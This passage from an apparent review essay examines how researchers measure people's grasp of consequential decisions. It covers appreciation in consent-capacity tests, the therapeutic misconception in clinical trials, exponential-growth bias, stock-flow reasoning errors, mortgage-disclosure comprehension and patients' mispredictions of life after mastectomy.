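The reasoning questions come closer to testing whether participants grasp the consequences, because participants have to describe how joining or not joining would affect their daily lives. But the answers seem unstable. When the 26 women repeated the interview eight to ten weeks later, their reasoning scores were unrelated to their earlier ones. The researchers suspected that the women gave shorter answers because they had already explained themselves once. In a later adaptation of the interview, described in *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* (McCormack, Wylie and colleagues, 2019), participants named two consequences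 of joining a trial and received a point for each logical one. A minor consequence, such as "I'd have to take a pill", therefore scores the same as a serious one, such as "I might get ill and lose my job".

### Evidence that the two abilities come apart

Most of the evidence that people can understand facts without appreciating them comes from psychiatric patients. In 1995, Grisso and Appelbaum assessed 92 hospital patients with major depression, using forerunners of the MacCAT-T. Hindmarch and colleagues report that 5 patients (5.4 percent) scored in the impaired range on understanding, 11 (12.0 percent) on appreciation and 7 (7.6 percent) on reasoning, and that 22 (23.9 percent) were impaired on at least one measure. If the impaired groups had overlapped completely, that total would have been about 12 percent, so mostly different patients were impaired on each measure.

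The review says 17 patients were impaired on understanding, appreciation or both, but its separate counts of 5 and 11 add up to only 16. Whichever figure is wrong, hardly anyone can have failed both. That fits the view that the abilities are separate, but with so few failures it is weak evidence. If the two abilities were unrelated, fewer than one of the 92 patients would be expected to fail both by chance. The review also repeats the same figures for a 2003 study of 35 patients. Five out of 35 would be 14 percent, not 5.4, so this looks like a copying error.

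Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, interviewed 39 psychiatric inpatients within three days of admission. Patients with more severe symptoms tended to score lower on appreciation (a correlation of 0.54 in size), but severity was almost unrelated to understanding (0.04). The three psychiatrists who rated the interviews agreed almost perfectly, so careless marking can't explain the difference between the two abilities.

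However, the MacCAT-T appreciation score may partly measure whether the patient agrees with the doctor. Patients earn points partly by acknowledging the disorder and the possible value of treatment, so a suspicious patient who rejects the diagnosis loses points even if the diagnosis is wrong. Among the patients studied, suspiciousness was the symptom most closely tied to low appreciation, and the hospital had admitted 59 percent of them against their will.

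Researchers disagree about how closely understanding and appreciation are related. Among the 26 women with depression, the two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.03, but Morán-Sánchez and colleagues write that they generally correlate highly. Both could be true, because a correlation depends on who is in the sample. If a study includes healthy people and people with advanced dementia, those with dementia will do badly on both measures, so the scores will be correlated. The women with depression nearly all understood the trial well, so there was little variation in understanding that could correlate with appreciation.

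An experiment that changes one ability but not the other would be better evidence. McCormack and colleagues came close in a study of 89 people with fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. Half of them learned about an imaginary drug trial from a tablet program with narration and an animated guide, while a researcher went through a paper form with the others. Overall, the program made no difference. Among participants with higher IQs, it improved understanding but not appreciation or reasoning. One would expect this if explaining facts more clearly doesn't help people apply them to themselves, but a scale with only three questions could easily miss a small improvement.

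### Too few questions, and too easy for healthy adults

The usual statistic for how consistently a set of questions ranks people is Cronbach's alpha, which is at most 1. In the fragile X study it was 0.89 for the 13 understanding questions and 0.63 for the three appreciation questions. One might conclude that appreciation is a vaguer thing to measure, but alpha also depends on the number of questions. If *k* is the number of questions and *r* the average correlation between any two of them, then roughly

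alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Solving this for *r* gives about 0.38 for the understanding questions and 0.36 for the appreciation questions. With 13 appreciation questions of the same quality, alpha would be about 0.88. So the low alpha seems to come from the small number of questions, and researchers could raise it by writing more. They would also have to keep the questions open-ended. McCormack and colleagues used multiple-choice versions and let people try again after a wrong answer, so a participant could earn appreciation points by recognising the right option.

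Adding questions won't help if everybody gets them right. Morán-Sánchez and colleagues gave the MacCAT-CR to 50 people with mild illnesses such as high blood pressure and 52 people being treated for addiction. On appreciation, those with mild illnesses averaged 5.7 out of 6 and those with addictions 5.0. With an average of 5.7, the scale can hardly distinguish a healthy adult who has thought hard about a trial from one who has only avoided obvious mistakes. Scores were also high in the first study of the MacCAT-T, where 78 percent of patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder got the top appreciation score.

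This is because the interviews are meant to help clinicians judge whether a patient's capacity falls below some minimum, and easy questions suit that purpose. Nobody designed the three questions to measure how well an ordinary executive or violinist grasps a particular decision.

Appreciation often has little influence even on judgments of capacity. Morán-Sánchez and colleagues required at least 20 points out of 26 on understanding and made the final decision by clinical interview. They set no minimum for appreciation, partly because the understanding scale has better statistical properties. By this method, 16 percent of the people with mild illnesses lacked the capacity to consent to an imaginary trial of a headache drug. The consent form had a reading level of 13, roughly that of a first-year university student, so some of these people may simply have found it hard to read.

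### Patients who appreciate a risk and don't care

Hindmarch and colleagues reviewed the literature on depression and found that ethicists who wrote about particular cases kept identifying appreciation as the ability that depression damages, but studies that scored appreciation found only mild impairment. The reviewers thought measurement problems were a likely reason for the discrepancy.

In one case, a man called John Smith had severe depression and a treatable lung condition. He refused treatment and died, and nobody had tried to treat the depression. Leeman, who described the case, distinguished being able to restate the consequences of a decision from considering what they mean in one's own situation. An assessor can check fairly easily whether someone can restate the consequences, but it is much harder to tell whether he is considering his own death or only mentioning it.

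The philosopher Carl Elliott thought that a depressed person could have intact understanding and appreciation of a risk and still care too little about himself to be accountable for the decision. Such a person might believe that the risk applies to him, see what it would do to his life, and not mind. No question about beliefs would reveal this, and someone who is calm about the risk because he has weighed it might give the same answers.

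Jodi Halpern describes patients whose emotions fix their view of the future so firmly that they only seem to deliberate, and she holds that real appreciation has to be "responsive to evidence". An interviewer could test for this by offering a relevant fact and seeing whether the person's view changes. The cardiologist might tell Leo about a fit man of sixty who had a serious bleed on a blood thinner. If Leo says "then I suppose it could happen to me", his earlier answer was probably a careless assumption. If he immediately finds a reason why that man's case doesn't apply to him, she has learned more than she would have from a score of 0.

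### The therapeutic misconception

Leo's trust that nobody would offer him a harmful trial resembles the best-known failure of appreciation in research. The participant who told an interviewer that she hoped chance would not decide her treatment was a 25-year-old with a college education, according to *Therapeutic Misconception*, a Psychiatric News report on a 2021 lecture by Appelbaum. She was in a trial of two drugs and a placebo. When the interviewer asked what "random" meant, she correctly explained it as a lottery. She then wondered aloud whether the researchers were using a lottery in her own study, and decided that they weren't.

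Appelbaum and his colleagues reported in 1987 on 88 participants in psychiatric research. Sixty percent were unaware of the random assignment, half thought the researchers would adjust their dose to their clinical needs, and 44 percent did not realise that they might get an inactive placebo. Some researchers objected that they would expect this of psychiatric patients, but later studies found the same kinds of misunderstanding in trials for all kinds of illness.

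Researchers agree less about what the misconception includes. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, propose defining it by whether people understand the scientific purpose of research, whatever other reasonable goals a trial may have. They deliberately exclude overestimating one's chance of benefit, which other researchers include when it comes from misunderstanding how trials work. Prevalence figures from studies that use different definitions are therefore hard to compare.

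Wanting to get better is not a misconception under any of these definitions. About 80 percent of the 26 women in the psychotherapy trial had joined at least partly to get help for their depression, and roughly a third gave no other reason. This worried the researchers, but the therapy was free and came from a well-known centre. A woman could fully understand that her schedule would be set at random and still think the trial offered the best help she was likely to get.

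Patients also get some of their ideas from doctors. Heynemann and colleagues quote the American guidelines for cancer care, which state that "the best management of any patient with cancer is in a clinical trial". Trials have had acronyms such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL. Someone who concludes from such guidelines and names that a trial is a superior form of treatment has largely understood what they imply.

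### Measuring the misconception

Grisso and his colleagues interviewed 225 participants from 44 studies for 30 to 45 minutes each. They started with broad questions, such as how the person had heard about the study and why they had signed up. The order mattered because people can infer from specific questions what the interviewer wants. At this stage, some participants revealed that they didn't know their treatment was part of a research project.

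A scorer then read the whole interview for two kinds of belief. Some participants might expect a medical benefit that was impossible or inconsistent with the trial's design, and some might believe that the researchers would tailor treatment to their needs when the design didn't allow it. The same transcript also gave a MacCAT-CR understanding score, so the researchers could compare what a person knew about the trial with what the person expected from it.

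Few trials have the resources to interview every participant. Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic Misconception in Research Subjects*, tried to replace the interview with a short questionnaire. They interviewed 220 people in trials at four American medical centres, also gave them 28 statements, and kept the ten statements that worked best. Total scores run from 10 to 50, and a higher score means more misconception. One statement is that the study's purpose is to give everyone in it the best possible treatment, and another is that a researcher's most important task is to make sure the research helps the people taking part.

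Judged by the interviews, 50.5 percent of participants showed some misconception. The questionnaire was only moderately good at finding them. At the cut-off that Appelbaum and colleagues thought best, it detected 72 percent of the people with a misconception and correctly cleared 61 percent of those without one. Out of 200 people like these, it would work out roughly as follows:

| | Interview finds a misconception | Interview finds none |
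| --- | --- | --- |
| High score on the questionnaire | 73 | 39 |
| Low score on the questionnaire | 28 | 60 |

A high score therefore raises the probability of a misconception from about 50 to 65 percent. It could help a recruiter decide whom to talk to again, but Appelbaum and colleagues warn that it can't establish whether a particular person is mistaken.

The wording may explain part of the weakness. The published examples are about the study or about researchers, and they include the person answering only as one of "everyone". The 25-year-old who understood lotteries in general might well have rejected the statement that a study gives everyone individual treatment, but still believed that she would get it. In all the published examples, agreeing also counts as a sign of misconception. If that is true of the other statements too, people who tend to agree with whatever they read will look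 more mistaken than they are, as they do on QuIC's three statements about standard, proven and risk-free treatment.

*Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* (Reijula, Pietilä and colleagues, 2017) reports a Finnish survey that sent statements about trials to members of a patients' association and analysed 681 replies. About 94 percent of respondents agreed that the essential goal of trials is to find better treatment for future patients, yet only 22 percent rejected the statement that trials mainly seek the best medication for the participants. The other 78 percent include people who ticked "cannot say", so the researchers overstate the result when they write that nearly 80 percent believed the statement.

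Across the whole survey, knowledge of trials and therapeutic misconception were uncorrelated (0.015). But "agree" was the right answer to all nine knowledge statements and counted as a misconception on all 12 of the others. People who agree with everything would have scored high on both, which would hide any tendency for knowledgeable people to have fewer misconceptions. The result therefore doesn't prove that learning the facts does nothing to correct the misconception. Some of the 12 statements also weren't misconceptions. One was that the respondent would join a trial only if dissatisfied with his or her current medication, which is a sensible position for someone who understands trials.

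People may also misunderstand the question. *Could the High Prevalence of Therapeutic Misconception Partly Be a Measurement Problem?* is based on the hypothesis that people asked about the purpose of research answer with their own purpose in joining. If so, a patient who replies "to help me get better" would be truthfully explaining why they joined. The first appreciation question in the psychotherapy trial has the same ambiguity, since a woman who joined for her own benefit might easily say yes to it. Reijula and colleagues concluded that closed-ended questions can't fully settle what people think a trial is for. A follow-up such as "and why are the researchers doing it?" would settle much of this.

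### Estimates of one's own chances

A person can know that she is in research and that a computer will pick her treatment, and still be far too hopeful about the result. Horng and Grady call this therapeutic misestimation, which means greatly overestimating the chance of benefit or underestimating the chance of harm. According to Heynemann and colleagues, Horng and Grady think that therapeutic misconception is always an ethical problem, because the person is wrong about what kind of activity she has joined, but that how much a misestimation matters depends on its size and on what is at stake for her.

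A researcher can't call a patient's estimate wrong without knowing the correct figure, which is often unavailable for new drugs. Heynemann and colleagues compare three reviews of early cancer trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. Tumours responded in 4.2 percent of patients between 1974 and 1982, 10.6 percent between 1991 and 2002, and 12.2 percent between 2000 and 2019. A patient who put her chance at one in eight would have been about three times too hopeful in 1980 and roughly right more recently. Even the recent figure is an average over many drugs, and her trial is meant to find out how well one of them works. A response also means that a scan showed the tumour shrinking, which may not lengthen her life, so she and the researcher could have different benefits in mind.

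Jansen and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by studying optimism instead. They distinguish a generally hopeful disposition from unrealistic optimism, a bias about a particular event that can distort a decision. Psychologists often test for this bias by asking people to compare themselves with others in the same position. If most participants in a trial think they are more likely to benefit than the average participant, a researcher can infer that the group is probably too optimistic without knowing the true chance of benefit.

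The comparison can mislead when risks are uneven. Suppose 10 out of 100 people in Leo's trial are frail and have an 11 percent chance of a serious bleed, while the other 90 have a 1 percent chance. The average is 2 percent, as the consent form states, yet 90 of the 100 could truthfully say that their risk is below average. Leo's remark that bleeds happen to frail people might be a good guess about who bleeds most, but he is wrong to conclude that a lower risk means no risk.

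The wording of the question could also change how mistaken people appear. Suppose a researcher asks half the patients in an early cancer trial how many people out of 100 the treatment will help, and asks the other half how confident they are that it will help them. If patients tend to give a higher number for their own confidence, a study using only the confidence question would report more misestimation than one using only the frequency question, even if both groups of patients knew the same facts.

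A patient who says "I'm 90 percent sure it will work for me" may be making a bad forecast, or she may be expressing hope or determination rather than estimating her chances. She may know that the treatment helps about 12 people in 100 but feel that saying "12 percent" about herself would be giving up. The second interpretation seems right for many patients, so researchers who treat every high number as a misunderstanding are probably exaggerating the problem.

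This reply doesn't explain every high number, though, because hope and false belief should lead to different plans. Someone who is only hoping will still write a will or ask what treatment comes next if this one fails, while someone who believes the chance is 90 percent has little reason to do either. The reply also works better for benefits than for harms. If Leo says he is sure he won't bleed because he wants to stay cheerful, he may still phone the hospital when he has a sudden headache. If he believes it, he may go to bed after taking an aspirin, which can make a bleed worse.

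An interviewer can learn a good deal by asking about both the risk to patients in general and the person's own risk. Leo would answer "two in a hundred" for the patients and "none" for himself. If asked only about the patients, he would seem perfectly informed. With both answers, the cardiologist could ask him to explain the difference, and his explanation would show whether he was hoping, reasoning about frailty or simply exempting himself.

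### A trial that tried to reduce the misconception

Appelbaum and several colleagues suspected that people hold on to the misconception because they hear about a trial while thinking about their own illness, and interpret each new fact in terms of it. If so, explaining the trial in more detail won't help much, and it might be better to first change how people are thinking about it. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues tested this in *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) with patients in Massachusetts who had heart disease, cancer, depression, diabetes or high blood pressure.

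Each patient considered an imaginary trial for their own illness, modelled on real trials. For example, patients with diabetes heard about a comparison of two inhaled insulins. Everyone watched a narrated consent presentation on a tablet. A randomly chosen half first watched 12 minutes of slides about why trials work as they do. The slides explained that researchers run a trial because they don't know which treatment is better, and that they can't influence who gets which. They also explained why researchers limit doses and keep doctors and patients from knowing who is getting which treatment, and stressed that all of this serves the science and not the participants' care.

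The patients then filled in the ten-statement questionnaire, and 154 completed the study. The 80 who saw only the consent presentation averaged 30.9, close to the midpoint of the scale, while the 74 who also saw the slides averaged 24.9. The difference of 6.0 points had a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 10. Christopher and colleagues had decided beforehand that 5 points would be a meaningful difference. They describe 6 points as equivalent to two or three answers changing from wrong to right.

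The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the patients who saw the slides, which would make the difference only 4.5 points, below that threshold. The 24.9 is probably right, since it matches the main results and the reported difference of 6.0. The slides seem to have lowered the scores on either figure, but the benefit could be smaller than reported.

The meaning of the lower scores is less certain. People read in the slides that a trial's methods exist to produce valid results and not to improve participants' care, and minutes later they could reject, on the questionnaire, the statement that a study's purpose is to give everyone the best treatment. Some may have changed how they thought about their own place in a trial, while others may have recognised the point from the slides. An interviewer who asked each patient "how would they choose your treatment?", perhaps a week later, could have distinguished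 between these two groups, but Christopher and colleagues used only the questionnaire, and only once.

Researchers have worried that patients who lose the misconception will refuse to join trials. In this study, 45 of the 80 patients who saw only the consent presentation were willing to join (56 percent), as were 38 of the 74 who also saw the slides (51 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Psychiatric News reports that Appelbaum took this as a sign that the worry is unwarranted, but the study was too small to establish that. By a rough calculation, the slides' effect could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of about 21 percentage points to a rise of about 11, and the larger drop would seriously hurt recruitment for many trials. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not plan the study to detect a difference in willingness.

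The comparison between willing and unwilling patients is more reassuring. Their misconception scores were almost identical, at 27.9 and 27.8, so the misconception doesn't seem to be why people said yes. But every trial in the study was imaginary, and the researchers had excluded anyone whose doctor expected to invite them into a real one. A patient with nothing at stake loses nothing by giving up the idea that a trial will look after him, but giving it up may be much harder for someone who has run out of other treatments.

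## Tasks that ask people to predict compounding and accumulation

Consent tests rarely ask a person to work out where things will stand in a few years if she says yes. Psychologists have asked people to make such predictions since at least 1975, and economists who study household finance later took up the method. Most of their questions are about savings, loans or the spread of disease. Answers to these questions are easier to score than Leo's estimate of his chance of a bleed, because anyone with a calculator can find out what a savings account will hold in 20 years. The examiner can therefore tell how wrong an answer is and in which direction.

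### Growth that people treat as a straight line

Suppose $100 earns 10 percent a year for 20 years. It earns $10 in the first year and $11 in the second, because the first year's interest also earns interest. After 20 years the account holds about $673, but someone who adds $10 for each year expects $300. This error is an example of exponential-growth bias, the tendency to judge compound growth as closer to a straight line than it is.

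In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) gave 569 American adults this problem and nine others. Each question described two assets and asked what one would have to be worth at the start for both to end up equal. Participants had a week to answer at home and could use a calculator or ask a friend. An answer within 10 percent of the correct value earned 80 cents, a less accurate one earned less, and one off by more than half earned nothing.

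Levy and Tasoff describe each person's accuracy with a single number, α (alpha). If a dollar grows at an interest rate i for T periods, a person with accuracy α expects it to become

(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT

The formula gives the correct compound interest when α is 1, because the second term disappears, and simple interest when α is 0. For values in between, the person calculates as if part of the interest compounds, at a lower rate, and the rest is set aside and earns nothing.

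| α | Expected value of $100 after 20 periods at 10 percent (own arithmetic) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | $300 |
| 0.53 | $375 |
| 0.9 | $580 |
| 1 | $673 |

The paper's results section reports a median α of 0.53, though its introduction gives 0.6. On this problem, an α of 0.53 puts a person's answer only a fifth of the way from the straight-line answer to the correct one, rather than about halfway. A third of the participants had an α of zero, and 4 percent were completely correct.

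A low α doesn't simply mean that someone can't handle percentages. Participants had to work out what $100 would become after one period at 4 percent, where nothing compounds. About three-quarters correctly answered $104, and mistakes on that question were unrelated to α. But on some harder questions about regular saving, a third of the answers were lower than the sum of the deposits, which is an error in addition regardless of what those people thought about interest.

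Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic problems from conceptual ones. Someone may know that interest earns interest and still be unable to multiply 1.1 by itself 20 times. Among Levy and Tasoff's participants, the 6 percent who said they had used an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, against 0.56 for the others. The calculators may have helped, or people who already understood compounding may have been more likely to use one. The difference may not matter much for a test of grasp, since a person who realises that she can't trust her guess has understood something important about compounding.

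Another question suggests that many participants could do the arithmetic but didn't see which calculation they needed. It compared two assets that grew at the same rate, one for nine periods and the other for ten. The nine shared periods cancel out, leaving one period's growth, which three-quarters of participants had calculated correctly. Only 19 percent answered this question correctly, and 67 percent erred in the direction that exponential-growth bias predicts.

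### What the error predicts

A test of grasp should be related to what people go on to do. Levy and Tasoff had financial records for 296 of their participants. Among people with similar incomes, ages and education, someone with an α of 1 had between 55 and 90 percent more in savings and investments than someone with an α of 0, depending on how the sample was weighted. α was also unrelated to education. This is better evidence of construct validity than there is for the consent questionnaires, whose scores tend to rise with schooling and haven't been shown to predict much. But people with money to manage may learn how it grows, so the causation could run the other way, as Levy and Tasoff acknowledge.

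The test measures individuals less precisely. Of 126 people whose first ten answers gave an α of zero, 62 percent got zero again on a second set of ten. Levy and Tasoff report considerable measurement error.

In 1983, the US Survey of Consumer Finances asked people to imagine buying a room of furniture for $1,000 and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly instalments. *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007) used the answers to measure how far people underestimate the interest rate that a set of payments implies, and found that over 90 percent underestimated it.

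A buyer who borrows $1,000 and expects to repay $100 a month for a year, or $1,200 in all, can easily mistake the extra $200 for 20 percent interest. The true annual rate is about 35 percent, because she owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. The survey question is therefore an indirect measure of exponential-growth bias. Stango and Zinman show that the bias can produce the error, but so can forgetting that the debt shrinks. Levy and Tasoff add that the answer also depends on what people believe about typical interest rates, and that nobody paid the respondents for accuracy.

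Even so, the households that underestimated most paid interest rates three to four percentage points higher on loans from finance companies after 1981, when a change in the law weakened the enforcement of rules that make lenders state the annual rate. They did not pay significantly more on bank loans, where regulators supervised disclosure closely, or on finance-company loans from before the change. Stango and Zinman got similar results when they compared different loans held by the same household, so the pattern probably doesn't come from biased households being riskier customers.

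This suggests that a borrower who is bad at the calculation can come to little harm if someone reliably does it for her. In a companion article, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that more biased households borrow more, save less, use financial advice more, and benefit more from it. A low score is therefore most worrying when the person has to decide without an adviser or a printed rate.

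### The same growth in different words

People's answers depend a good deal on how the examiner describes the growth. In Levy and Tasoff's model, everyone correctly calculates growth over a single period, so the error grows with the number of periods in the question. They mention a leading British payday lender that advertised loans at "1 percent per day". If interest compounds daily and the borrower repays nothing, a debt of £100 becomes about £3,780 after a year. A borrower who assumes linear growth expects £465. The same borrower would make no mistake if the lender quoted the yearly rate, because the year would then be a single period.

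Doubling times also help people predict compounding. Money that grows by 10 percent a year doubles roughly every seven years, and repeated doubling is much easier to work out in one's head. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, described growth to one group by its rate and to another by its doubling time, and the bias toward underestimating growth was much smaller in the second group. A researcher who used only growth rates would therefore conclude that people understand less than a researcher who used only doubling times would.

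Schonger and Sele also asked what would happen if growth slowed from a high rate to a lower one. This is closer to most real decisions, which are between faster and slower growth rather than between growth and none. Participants vastly underestimated the difference. Arithmetic explains part of the error. Over 20 years, $100 becomes $673 at 10 percent and $265 at 5 percent, a difference of $408. Someone who assumes straight-line growth would answer $300 and $200, which captures almost half of the final sum at 10 percent but only a quarter of the difference. But participants did worse than their answers to the simpler growth questions would predict, so someone who predicts growth fairly well may still misjudge the effect of slowing it.

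### People in a department store

People can misjudge accumulation even when nothing compounds. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) describes experiments with a graph showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. The number of people inside the store is a "stock", a quantity that builds up or runs down, and the numbers entering and leaving each minute are "flows". The stock rises whenever more people enter than leave.

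The first participants were 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all of whom had taken calculus.

| Question | Right answer | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When did the most people enter? | Minute 4 | 96% |
| When did the most people leave? | Minute 21 | 95% |
| When were the most people in the store? | Minute 13 | 44% |
| When were the fewest people in the store? | Minute 30 | 31% |

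The last two answers require no calculation. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave than enter after that, so the store must be fullest at minute 13. The graph also clearly shows that the store loses more people after minute 13 than it gained before, so it is emptiest at the end.

People who misjudged when the store was fullest most often chose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. In a later experiment, 282 MIT students drew the number of people in the store from a graph of the flows. Nearly half drew it wrongly, and 71 percent of the wrong drawings had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow.

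Outside the laboratory, people make this mistake about government debt, which keeps growing as long as there is a deficit, even a shrinking one. *Learning How Accumulation Works* gives the example of the Beijing authorities, who underestimated how long the city's pollution would take to clear before the 2008 Olympics. The violinist could make the same mistake about a drug that harms nerves faster than they heal. If her doctor lowered the dose, she might think the damage was shrinking when it was only growing more slowly.

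Cronin and colleagues tested several less troubling explanations. They cut the graph to 12 minutes and presented the same figures as a line graph, a bar graph, a table and a paragraph of text, and concluded that presentation wasn't the cause. They are probably right, but only about 60 to 80 people saw each version, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Sixty-nine percent of people who saw the bar graph found the fullest minute, compared with 52 percent of those who saw the line graph.

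Presentation affected which mistakes people made. Among those who misidentified the minute when the store was fullest, 44 percent of the line-graph group chose the minute when net inflow peaked, but only 3 percent of the table group did. Most of the table group's mistakes were answers of "can't be determined". Some of them may have thought they needed to know how many people were in the store at the start. So people may fall back on the correlation heuristic when a graph has a conspicuous peak, rather than failing to solve the problem because of it.

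An incentive to try harder made little difference. Cronin and colleagues told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once they had all four answers right but would otherwise have to stay for an hour. On the first attempt, 16 percent found the fullest minute, compared with 19 percent of a group without this incentive. The researchers then marked the wrong answers and let the students try again as often as they liked. After six more attempts, about four in five had each of the two stock questions right, and the rest never got them right. By then, a student could have found the answers by ruling out minutes.

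### Mortgage costs with the form on the table

The store and savings account problems are invented and have very little text, whereas mortgage forms are long and people sign them with their homes at stake. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2007) tested mortgage forms for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) with 819 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Each person received the papers for two imaginary loans and answered questions about what the loans would cost. Half used the forms that American lenders gave customers at the time, and half used Lacko and Pappalardo's own prototype.

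Participants could look at the forms throughout, so forgetting can't explain their mistakes. They answered 61 percent of the questions correctly with the current forms and 80 percent with the prototype. Borrowers with good credit did only slightly better on the current forms than borrowers with poor credit (62 versus 60 percent).

| What participants had to identify | Wrong with current forms | Wrong with prototype |
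| --- | --- | --- |
| The loan amount | 51% | 13% |
| A charge for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| A penalty for refinancing after two years | 68% | 44% |
| Which of two loans was cheaper | 37% | 24% |
| A very large final payment | 30% | 30% |

The forms themselves caused some of the failures. The current form stated only that a borrower "may" have to pay a penalty for refinancing, so even a careful reader could not have been sure whether one applied. Still, a third of the participants did not recognize that a penalty was possible.

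Mistakes in comparing two loans are harder to excuse. The loans had the same interest rate and monthly payment, but one had about $1,000 more in fees. If everyone who didn't know which loan was cheaper guessed between the two, then only about 26 percent knew the answer when using the current forms, and 52 percent when using the prototype.

The question about the final payment, which lenders call a balloon payment, comes closest to requiring a prediction. In one of the loans, the borrower paid only interest for ten years and then owed about $190,000, roughly the whole amount borrowed. The prototype highlighted this payment, yet 30 percent of participants missed it with either form. A family that missed it in real life could lose its home. The average score of 80 percent does not reflect that risk, because the balloon payment counts for no more than the settlement charges.

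Lacko and Pappalardo also interviewed 36 recent borrowers, who brought their mortgage papers. Many had loans that cost significantly more than they believed, and some seem to have learned only during the interview about restrictions such as penalties for early repayment. Yet on average the borrowers rated the two current forms 7.0 and 8.3 out of 10 for how easy they were to understand.

These questions mostly test whether people can find and compare costs. A borrower could answer all of them correctly and still not foresee how she would raise $190,000 in ten years. The study is strong evidence that a better form helps people use the information in it, but it can't show whether they would make better plans.

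### Knowing about the error without correcting it

People often know that others underestimate exponential growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment on the spread of the coronavirus in which 83 or 91 percent of participants, depending on the wording, expected others to guess too low. The participants still guessed too low themselves.

*Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were too confident both in their answers about compound growth and in their ability to find the answers with a spreadsheet. People who think they are right don't look for help. In *The Role of Time Preferences and Exponential-Growth Bias in Retirement Savings*, Goda, Levy and colleagues studied exponential-growth bias together with present bias, the tendency to value the present over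 the future. They found that being unaware of one's own biases was linked to lower retirement savings, separately from the biases themselves. An examiner can therefore learn more by asking both for a prediction and for how sure the person is of it. Someone who predicts $300 and adds that she would want to check has less need of protection than someone who gives the same answer with certainty.

### Whether training carries over

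Formal education helps surprisingly little with these tasks. Calculus is the mathematics of accumulation, yet more than half of the MIT students who had studied it misjudged when the store was fullest. Foltice and Langer (2015), in *Exponential Growth Bias Matters*, found that older American college students were more likely than younger ones to say they had learned about compound interest, but did no better on the problems. Many of them would have passed a consent test that asked "do you know what compound interest is?"

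A good visual aid may not help either. After the first ten questions, Levy and Tasoff gave 185 of their participants a graph beneath each new problem. It showed how $100 would grow at the relevant interest rate over any number of years the participant chose, so on the simplest problems they could almost read off the answer. Their estimates were no better than those of the 384 people without the graph. Levy and Tasoff suspect that the people who would have used the graph were already using other tools.

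Shorter and more direct help has worked at least once. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports three studies from the pandemic. In one, a three-sentence instruction to avoid the bias reduced it. In another, estimating the number of cases at four intermediate points before giving a final figure also reduced it. The second method makes sense given Levy and Tasoff's results, since people who can work out one period only need a reason to repeat the calculation. But both studies measured improvement only on the problem participants had been helped with, and people who get better at estimating virus cases may still misjudge a loan as badly as before.

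Cronin and colleagues came closer to testing transfer, the use of something learned on one problem to solve another. They gave 37 undergraduates a practice task in which ten people entered an empty store every minute and five left, and asked how many were inside after each of five minutes. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. All the students then saw another five-minute graph of the store, with changing flows, and had to find the minute when it was fullest. None of those who had failed the practice task found it, and 10 of the 19 who had passed did.

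Nine students failed to apply what they had learned about one store to another store only minutes later. Practice may have helped a little, since 27 percent of the whole group identified the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 8 percent of similar students in an earlier term who had no practice. The nine who failed matter more for testing consent, because they had shown that they could do the calculation, and anyone who tested only that would have concluded that they understood accumulation.

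In the pandemic studies, people who received help with their predictions also became more willing to support social distancing, so seeing where the growth led affected what they would accept. Prediction errors were larger among American conservatives than among liberals, which the researchers link to President Trump's incorrect remarks about the virus. A bad prediction on a topical question may therefore partly reflect whom a person trusts. A question about an invented savings account avoids this problem, but the examiner can't tell from it whether people would apply the same reasoning to a decision they care about.

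## Following people up after a hard-to-reverse choice

To study how people reason about a decision they care about, researchers can ask what they expect beforehand and compare it with what happens. People's predictions of their own future feelings, called affective forecasts, often overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect them. *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* found that healthy people failed to foresee how well patients adapt to treatment on a kidney machine. Patients make such mistakes too. Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, found that kidney transplants improved patients' quality of life, but by less than the patients had predicted.

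### Life after a mastectomy

Clara Lee and colleagues asked women about to have a breast removed how they expected to feel 12 months later, then asked them how they felt a year after the operation. *Accuracy of Predictions of Patients With Breast Cancer of Future Well-being* (2018) reports on 96 of them, 42 of whom had immediate breast reconstruction. The table gives some of the average scores. Quality of life is scored out of 100, and the other scales are much shorter.

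| | Predicted | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No reconstruction** | | |
| Quality of life | 68 | 74 |
| Satisfaction with breasts, clothed | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Numbness | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| **Reconstruction** | | |
| Satisfaction with breasts, unclothed | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Sexual attractiveness, unclothed | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Numbness | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Women without reconstruction mostly did better than they expected, while women with it mostly did worse, but these averages are a poor guide to how any one woman did. The published test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 17 points for individual errors in predicting quality of life. Roughly a third of the women without reconstruction therefore probably did worse than they had predicted, even though the group did better on average.

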